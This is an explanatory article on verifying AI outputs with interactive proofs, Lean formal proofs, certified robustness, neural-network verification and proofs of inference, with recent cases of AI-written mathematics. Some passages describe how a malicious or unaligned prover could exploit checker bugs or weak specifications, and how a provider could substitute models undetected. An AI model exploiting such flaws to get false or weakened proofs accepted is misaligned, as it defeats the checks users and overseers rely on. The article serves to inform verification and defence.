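Recent language models can already act as provers for many verifiers without separate training. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 100 tasks, each with a true claim, a description of the protocol and a verifier to convince. The models could write and run code. The verifiers' soundness error was at most 1 in 8 million.

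The table shows averages over three runs for two OpenAI models.

| Kind of proof | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | 36 | 25.0 (69%) | 19.7 (55%) |
| Several rounds of questions | 40 | 21.0 (53%) | 9.3 (23%) |
| Existing proof tools | 24 | 16.0 (67%) | 12.3 (51%) |

These percentages don't predict how often a model could prove its answers to ordinary questions, because Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve when given extra information about the construction and that at least one weaker model failed. Since every claim was true, the results also don't show whether a verifier would accept a false one.

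Many failures were not mainly mathematical. In one analysed run of the 40 multi-round tasks, Sol failed 16, and 7 of those involved mistakes with the protocol, tools or time limit. Terra failed 31, and 18 of those involved such mistakes. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's successes from 9 to 14. General hints about the right method left the total at 9, while an explanation of how each problem had been constructed raised it to 22.

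Sol and Terra depended heavily on running code. On 18 of the tasks that needed only one certificate, removing every tool except access to the verifier reduced Sol's successes from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. It may therefore be best for a language model to write or choose a program that finds the proof, rather than produce the proof token by token as in the experiment on greatest common divisors.

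Shu and colleagues also tested whether experience with some verifiers helps with others. They had Sol write a study guide based on its attempts at the first two kinds of task, then gave the guide to Terra before it attempted a larger set of 48 tasks with existing proof tools. Terra's success rate was 51%, compared with 36% when it used a guide written without that experience. The same approach raised Sol's rate from 65% to 73%, but Sol's results varied enough between runs that this gain could be due to chance.

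## Using a formal proof, and checking what it proves

Each verifier described so far handles one kind of problem, such as greatest common divisors or planar networks. A proof assistant is a program that can check a proof of almost any precise claim, if someone first writes the claim in the program's formal language. Most of the recent formal mathematics written by AI uses the proof assistant Lean. Isabelle and Coq are older alternatives.

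### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose the claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement: for all integers a and b, if a = 2k for some integer k and b = 2m for some integer m, then a + b = 2n for some integer n.
2. A person or a model supplies a proof. Here it sets n to k + m and cites the distributive law, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, which together form a proof term.
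4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of the logic and that the whole term proves the formal statement. If a step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

People usually use tactics, which are programs that search for suitable elementary steps, rather than writing the steps by hand. Lean's documentation says that bugs in tactics don't make the result less trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how many bad proofs a language model tries before it finds a good one.

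The formal proof is a certificate, and a kernel without bugs has a soundness error of zero. This proof also covers every pair of even numbers. A proof about a program can likewise cover every input, which gives a per-input guarantee for everything the program outputs.

### What the user still has to trust

The kernel is short, but it can contain bugs. Lean's developers fixed two serious ones in July 2026. Either bug let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted and then "prove" any theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). Ramana Kumar used the second to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that an independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the false proof. Nanoda did not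 have the same bug, but a proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, according to the notes for the second fix from Lean (2026).

Someone has to deliberately construct a proof that exploits a flaw in a checker, or train a model that finds one by accident. If users run several up-to-date checkers, such a proof is much less likely to get past all of them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker that can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, taking 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. The paper also proves parts of the kernel correct.

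Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a bug in a Lean function for cutting up text.

The user also has to trust the axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three standard ones, but a file can add others, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two further shortcuts. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing part of a proof, and everything that depends on that part is unproved. The tactic "native_decide" uses Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, for part of the checking.

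Definitions are easier to overlook. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another never gives less than zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose Bob's model answers that 7 solves x² − 40x − 84 = 0 and offers a Lean proof. In natural numbers, 49 − 280 = 0 and 0 − 84 = 0, so the kernel accepts the proof. Every number from 0 to 42 is a solution there. Lean treats plain whole numbers as natural numbers unless the file specifies otherwise, so a model could make this mistake without trying to cheat. If the statement specifies integers, the left side is −315 and the proof fails.

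### A specification for sorting

Even with sound definitions, a formal statement can fail to express what its author meant. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works, and writes this specification:

for every list x, each entry of sort(x) is at most as large as the next.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no entries that could be out of order. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that it does, even though the program is useless.

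Several obvious repairs are still too weak:

| Specification | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only values from the input | Turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, and with the same set of values as the input | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
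| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | None |

The last specification works because a list of numbers has only one rearrangement that is in order, so each input has one acceptable output. It would not be enough for sorting customers by surname if two customers called Smith had to stay in their original order. It also doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order meets the specification, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

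The developer can prove the sorting program correct, or make it a certifying algorithm and prove only its checker correct. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, the certificate is the original position of each entry. The checker confirms that the entries are in order, that each matches the input at the stated position, and that no position appears twice. Proving the program itself used to take a lot of effort. In the article's example, a 1,000-line compiler optimization needed a 10,000-line proof and more than a year of an expert's work.

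### How to review a formal statement

A reviewer has to understand the statement and everything it depends on, but doesn't have to follow the proof, which may be millions of lines long. The following steps would catch the mistakes described above.

1. Write the statement before seeing the proof, or take it from a source that had no part in the proof. Someone who struggles to prove a statement may weaken it until the proof works.
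2. Ask a second person to put the formal statement into ordinary words without seeing the original claim, then compare the two. Look for "some" in place of "every" and for conditions that the original lacks.
3. Look up each definition, including familiar ones such as subtraction and division. In Mathlib, 1/0 equals 0.
4. Find at least one case that meets all the assumptions. If the assumptions contradict one another, the theorem is true but applies to nothing.
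5. Test the statement on examples. For the input 3, 1, 2, the sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 2. Then try to meet it with a deliberately useless program.
6. List what the statement leaves out, such as running time, memory use and what happens to malformed inputs.
7. Have Lean print the axioms behind the theorem. Anything beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation.
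8. Run the proof through independent checkers on a computer that the prover doesn't control.

A tool called comparator automates much of the last step. The user writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the proof in isolation, rechecks it, and confirms that the theorem it proves matches the one in the file. Lean's documentation recommends adding external checkers when the prover may be malicious, and gives unaligned AI as one example.

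Bob probably can't read Lean. He could ask a second model to explain the statement, but its explanation might be wrong, and he would then be relying on that model's average accuracy. It would be better to use a statement that experts have already reviewed. On Lean's formalization leaderboard, people review each problem before it goes on the list, and comparator checks the solutions. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a project to write formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly without solutions. Anyone who later claims a proof can then use an existing statement.

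### AI-written mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind published its account of AlphaProof in *Nature* in November 2025. The system learned by attempting about 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. Training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem was still a useful exercise, because Lean could check a proof of the statement as written. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand, which made a solution to the wrong problem much less likely. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, with up to three days of computing. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 competition.

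By 2026, models were proving new results and translating long proofs that already existed. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) covers Axiom, a company that pairs readable proofs with Lean versions. In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof that its model had written. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, based on the prices OpenAI charges for another of its models.

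AI has quickly become better at translating proofs into formal language. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, using a group of AI agents that wrote about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. In November, Anthropic said the same job would take 30 hours. Axiom then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But the formalization of 26 textbooks that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper was full of errors.

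The most prominent case so far is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could have checked by reading it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and he said that he did not yet fully understand parts of it. The formal statement, however, takes only a few lines. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote a formal statement for Mathlib before anyone had a proof, which gave reviewers an independent version to compare with.

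A day later the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, after running several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy that could not execute malicious code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The joint certification covers whether the statement was the real problem, which Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed. In early December, Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) found that experts still considered the result sound, despite a widely shared claim to have debunked it.

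### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions Lean proofs for "many" of the results and promises to add more.

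Published counts of the formalized results vary. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results, which would be about 156 if each group has one main result. Quanta Magazine gives "about a third". By either count, more than half of the results had no formal proof. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results came out without full verification. The counts may differ because OpenAI kept adding proofs, or because some people counted only main results and others counted everything.

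OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unformalized results could contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. Within a day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Scientific American reported that outside experts had detected a significant error in the withdrawn papers.

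These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because few people had checked the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Poor writing also slows checking. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

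Someone who wants to use one of these results mainly needs to know whether it has a Lean proof with a faithful statement. If it does, errors in the other manuscripts don't matter unless they affect that statement. Without such a proof, the user is still in Bob's original position, even if the collection as a whole has a low error rate.

### A proven theorem with an unverified paper

A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without showing that the accompanying paper proves it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

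p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

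They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had shown that solutions can become infinite in finite time, and published both the paper and the code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in the code than in the paper.

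Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The main theorem is therefore safe to use if its formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper should look for it in the Lean code and read what it states there.

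Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people can still check a particular statement. The Riemann Hypothesis was well suited to such a check because mathematicians had long agreed on its meaning.

### Verified code

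In verified code generation, a model writes a program, a proof that it meets a formal specification, and sometimes the specification itself. *Verina*, a benchmark released in May 2025, tests each part separately on 189 programming tasks in Lean. In the first published results, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for 51.0%, and a successful proof for 3.6%, with one attempt at each. *CLEVER*, another 2025 benchmark, requires one proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people, and another that the code meets it. No model completed more than one of its 161 problems.

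When developers supply the specification, success rates vary widely by language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs), and 82% in Dafny. Dafny and Verus use automated solvers to fill in much of the proof. The tasks also differed between languages, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of language alone.

These scores are from 2025 models and almost certainly understate how well models write proofs today, given what they have since done in mathematics. The 49% failure rate for specifications includes some that Lean couldn't compile, so the rate of specifications with the wrong meaning was lower. It may be harder to reduce than the failure rate for proofs, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof, which lets the model try again, but doesn't detect a specification that is too weak. A weak specification also makes the proof easier.

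Suppose a model writes 1,000 sorting functions and a specification for each, and the kernel correctly accepts every proof, but 100 of the specifications don't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The user then has no guarantee that any of those 100 functions sorts correctly. Each may still work, so comparing its outputs with correct ones is useful even after a proof. If the developer instead writes a single specification and reviews it carefully, all 1,000 proofs can use it.

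Proofs also give no guarantee about anything they don't describe. In 2026, a researcher tested a program that had Lean proofs and found two bugs outside the proven code. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was in the software that Lean programs need to run.

### Which questions can have a formal guarantee

The main argument for using formal proofs more widely is that models can increasingly do the expert work that used to make them rare, and people can reuse a good specification for years. Cryptography is a natural place to start, because its algorithms have exact definitions and a single mistake can affect everyone who uses them. According to Lean's timeline, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 that it uses Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, its production cryptographic library.

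A specification can be useful without covering everything. A bank could prove that its software never creates money during a transfer, without specifying how the rest of the system should behave. This would rule out one kind of serious error for every input.

The main objection is that most questions people ask a model have no agreed specification. Nobody can define a fair summary in a form that a proof kernel could use. When experts disagree about the right answer, a formal definition that settled the matter would only state one side's opinion precisely. Even a question with an exact rule may depend on facts about the world. A proof can establish that a program applies the tax rules correctly to an income of $50,000, but not that the taxpayer earned $50,000.

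This objection is right about most everyday questions, and making proofs easier to produce will not change that. It is less persuasive for software, where many important requirements are precise and the same program may run millions of times. Many other tasks also have a part that someone can specify. For example, a lender can prove that its program calculates interest according to the contract and never charges more than the legal maximum. The lender must still predict whether a particular applicant will repay the loan, and no proof about the program can make that prediction certain.

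## Guarantees about the model that do not show the answer is right

Most questions have no formal specification, so Bob will rarely get a proof that his answer is correct. A provider can still give him a mathematical guarantee that small changes to his input would not have changed the output, that a particular model produced it, or that the model is as accurate as its owner claims. Any of these guarantees can hold when the answer is wrong.

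### Randomized smoothing

Image classifiers sometimes change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that no alteration up to a stated size will change the answer for one particular image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains such certificates by adding random noise to many copies of the image and using the classifier's most common answer.

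The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for every pixel value. Suppose the classifier returns class A for noisy copies of an image x with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. The most common answer is then A for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

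The formula describes the worst case. Of all classifiers that return A for 90% of the noisy copies of x, the one whose majority answer changes soonest as the image changes has a flat boundary between A and the other class. Since 90% of the noisy copies fall on the A side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. For an image on the boundary, half the noisy copies are classified as A, and for an image beyond it, most are classified as the other class.

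Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it. If the classifier returns A for 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies, then p_A is at least 90% with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore requires 100,000 runs of the model, and the chance that the random noise produces a wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. This bound holds for every input and any network design.

A radius of 0.64 is small for most purposes. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, moves each value by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating the image usually changes it far more.

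### Exact verification of small networks

Some tools analyse the network itself instead of sampling its answers. In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a tool assumes which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear and easy to check. The difficulty is that a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of zero and positive outputs.

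Verification tools avoid most of these combinations by first calculating rough limits on the output and splitting the problem only where the limits are inconclusive. Suppose a tool has to prove that a network's output is always positive. The network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output 1.5 − a − b. Each unit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, which gives a lower limit of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, too low to prove this. The tool then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is at least 0, b is 0 and the output is at least 0.5. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is again at least 0.5. These two cases cover every input, so the output is always positive.

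The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers compressed a very large table of advice into 45 neural networks with 300 units each. The networks take the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, and output one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Their tool also found an input on which a network violated a different property.

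This guarantee is stronger than stability because the property is one requirement for a correct answer. It rules out one dangerous mistake for every input in the stated range, but it doesn't show whether "weak left" or "strong left" is the right advice.

Tools can now handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 problems included ACAS Xu and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A typical problem consists of one network, one image and one limit on how much the image may change. Each set of problems has a total time limit of six hours, enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes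 each. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem about the networks included. A language model with 400 billion parameters is also about 3,000 times larger than VGG16.

The tools can also be wrong. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right result in advance. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample. A claim that a property holds is harder to check, and the organisers treat it as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that many tools' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while computers round. Very close to a decision boundary, the network in use may behave differently from the one in the proof.

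### A stable answer can be wrong

A classifier can be stable and still be wrong, like the earlier model that always outputs "No". Suppose a model for identifying mushrooms labels 99% of the noisy copies of a death cap photo "edible". With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, almost twice the radius in the earlier example. The certificate is valid, and it guarantees that the model will make the same mistake on every photo within that radius.

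Stability can even guarantee a mistake. Suppose a small tumour changes ten pixel values in a scan by 0.2 each. The distance between the scan with the tumour and the scan without it is 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63. If the model has a certified radius of 0.64 on the healthy scan, it must give both scans the same label, so one of the labels is wrong.

Researchers summarise these certificates with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is both right and certified stable to a given distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% on ImageNet photos at a distance of 0.5, with a model that was right on 67% of unaltered photos. Certified accuracy is an average over the input distribution, and measuring it requires the correct labels. A user who gets a certificate for a new image still doesn't know whether the model classified that image correctly.

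Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and 600 of the right answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones are certified stable. Its certified accuracy is 60%. Of the 650 certified answers, 50 (7.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. In this case, stability is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on the model.

Stability does imply correctness near an image if someone has confirmed the model's label for it and the correct label is the same everywhere within the certified radius. For example, if a model labels a photo "stop sign" and an inspector confirms that label, the certificate guarantees that slight tampering within the radius won't make the model answer "speed limit".

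### How a provider can prove which model answered

Bob's 90% also depends on which model answered him. A provider could advertise a model with a 90% score and use a cheaper one, and a single reply would rarely reveal the difference. With a proof of inference, the provider shows that the output is what one particular model produces for Bob's prompt. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the model's weights, x the prompt and r the seed for any random choices. The proof works as follows:

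1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Computers normally round after each operation, so the result depends on the order. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A proof needs one exact result.
2. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights.
3. For each request, the provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate values and proves that they fit together. In Sable, this uses the sumcheck protocol described earlier, with lookup tables for steps that are not sums or products. The provider derives the verifier's random numbers from a hash of its own messages, so the proof needs no conversation.
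4. Bob runs the verifier on the commitment, his prompt, the output and the proof. He doesn't need the weights.

Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so it treats numbers that differ by a multiple of that prime as equal. Modulo 101, for example, 110 and 9 are the same number, and a dishonest provider could replace one with the other. The proof must therefore also show that every intermediate value stays within limits that make this impossible.

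### What proofs of inference cost

These proofs have become much faster. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor.

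Another way to save time is to prove only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) have the provider commit to the values passed between segments of the model, then prove the first and last segments and a few random ones in between.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
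| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | the next token after 1,024 tokens | 223 s for 24 requests | 19 MB each | 17 to 21 s |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 segments | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |

The rows are not directly comparable because the hardware and the claims differ. Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 to 94 times per graphics processor. It also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before the first request, and that commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

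Proving only some segments saves money but makes a false one less likely to be caught. In the 70-billion-parameter test, the provider proved three of the 161 middle segments. If exactly one of the 161 was false, the chance of selecting it was 3/161, or 1.9%. According to Lim and Yong, an auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 for a 95% chance. The random choice must also come from outside the provider, which could otherwise keep trying new commitments until the sample missed the false segment.

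Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Their verifier starts at a random output unit and follows a random path back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. They chose this over checking units at random because, when a provider substitutes another model, the discrepancies tend to appear only in the later layers, so checks in early layers usually pass. In their experiments the method detected every substitution of a model that behaved very differently, and the attacks they tried on it failed. They have no proof that every attack would fail, and a provider could presumably substitute a model very similar to the advertised one without being caught.

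If Bob's computer can do some of the work, the provider may not need to produce a proof. In a variant of Freivalds's check, described earlier, a verifier stores a secret random combination of W's rows in advance and uses it to test a matrix product y = Wx. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the secret combination is twice the first row plus the second, which is (5, 8). For x = (5, 6), the provider returns y = (17, 39). Bob checks that 2 × 17 + 39 = 73 matches 5 × 5 + 8 × 6 = 73. The check takes little computation because Bob doesn't handle the whole matrix for each request. *Maverick* (2026), a separate system from the Llama model of the same name, also has the client check the products it delegates to the server. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond running the model.

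### What a valid proof of inference leaves open

A model can follow its weights exactly and still give a false answer. Solberg tested the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and it got 81.8% right. A provider could attach a valid proof that the model computed it to every answer, including the roughly 2,550 wrong ones. Solberg calculates a soundness error of about 1 in 10³¹ for the interactive form of the proof, which is the chance that a false computation would be accepted and doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

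Converting the model to whole numbers can introduce new errors. The original Qwen2.5-32B scored 83.2% on the same exam, and on a set of Wikipedia articles the two versions' most likely next token differed 13.7% of the time. In Lim and Yong's early experiments with another model, the conversion kept too little precision and the output was nonsense. A proof that the converted model had produced this output would still have been valid. Bob should therefore look for a benchmark score for the version that the proof covers.

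Bob also has to supply some of the verifier's inputs. If the provider supplies the commitment, it can commit to any model, so Bob needs a copy of the commitment from an independent source. He must see the full prompt, including any hidden instructions the provider adds. When the model makes random choices, Sable also uses a number chosen by Bob, which stops the provider from picking a seed that produces the answer it wants.

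Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens and assumes that the model makes no random choices. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, while Sable checks that the model really stopped there. Anthropic proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

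### Certifying the accuracy figure

Even if Bob knows which model answered, its owner may have exaggerated its accuracy. Anyone with enough labelled examples can measure the accuracy again, but labels are often expensive. Several kinds of interactive proof let a user check the claimed accuracy with fewer labels, because the owner does most of the work.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). An untrusted prover offers a model h, and a verifier with its own labelled examples decides whether to accept it. Let H be a class of models, such as all rules of a certain form. Two conditions must hold:

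- With an honest prover, the verifier accepts, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose average error is at most ε above that of the best model in H.
- With any prover, the verifier accepts a worse model with probability at most δ.

If ε is 2%, an accepted model has an error of at most 10% when the best model in H has an error of 8%, but the verifier can accept a model with an error of 42% when the best has 40%. This guarantee protects someone who pays another company to train a model and wants to check that it did the job properly. Goldwasser and colleagues found a class for which verifying takes far fewer examples than learning, but also one for which it takes almost as many.

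*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check a claimed accuracy or another average, such as the rate of harmful outputs. In the simplest version, the auditor draws a large random sample of inputs, the owner reports whether the model is right on each, and the auditor checks a few of the reports. If the model gets 88% of 10,000 sampled inputs right and the owner wants to claim 90%, the owner must misreport at least 200 results. If the auditor checks 150 reports at random instead of all 10,000, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%.

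In general, to distinguish accuracies that differ by g, the auditor needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g with the owner's help and 1/g² without it. The auditor still has to collect about 1/g² inputs, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this when the inputs come from the real world and the true accuracy isn't close to 0% or 100%. Synthetic inputs from a shared generator would reduce the number the auditor has to collect, but the certificate would then describe accuracy on synthetic inputs. The owner must also not change the model after learning which inputs the auditor will use.

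Disagreements about what counts as correct make the certificate less precise. If the owner's and auditor's evaluators disagree on 3% of outputs, the protocol works only when the gap between claimed and true accuracy is more than twice that, or 6 percentage points. It could not distinguish a claimed accuracy of 90% from a true accuracy of 88%. This matters most for properties such as harmlessness, which careful people often judge differently.

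Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a user who has to choose the better of two models and can question two competing provers, at least one of them honest. In their example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction takes an expensive experiment. Each prover reports what it claims are the correct results for a sample of proteins. If the provers disagree about any protein, the researcher does one experiment to find out which of them gave a false result, and uses the other's reports for everything else. If they agree, the reports are right because at least one prover is honest.

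When both models are very accurate, a random sample may contain no errors from either. The researcher then needs examples on which the two models disagree, since only these affect which is better. Canetti and colleagues show how the provers can supply a random sample of these examples in a way that exposes cheating. If all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model's error is then, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the better model's. This may take the provers an enormous amount of computing, and the method fails if they collude. It also doesn't show that either model is good. If one is wrong on 40% of inputs and the other on 50%, the researcher learns only to choose the first.

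These protocols protect whoever pays for, audits or chooses a model. They still certify only an average, so none of them gives Bob a bound on the error for his own question.

### When each certificate is useful

A robustness certificate is the right choice when the main risk is a small disturbance to an input that the system would otherwise handle correctly, such as sensor noise or slight tampering with a photo. It doesn't help against an opponent who can submit any input. Exact verification is most useful for small networks that control machines, where engineers can describe a dangerous output precisely even if they can't define the best one.

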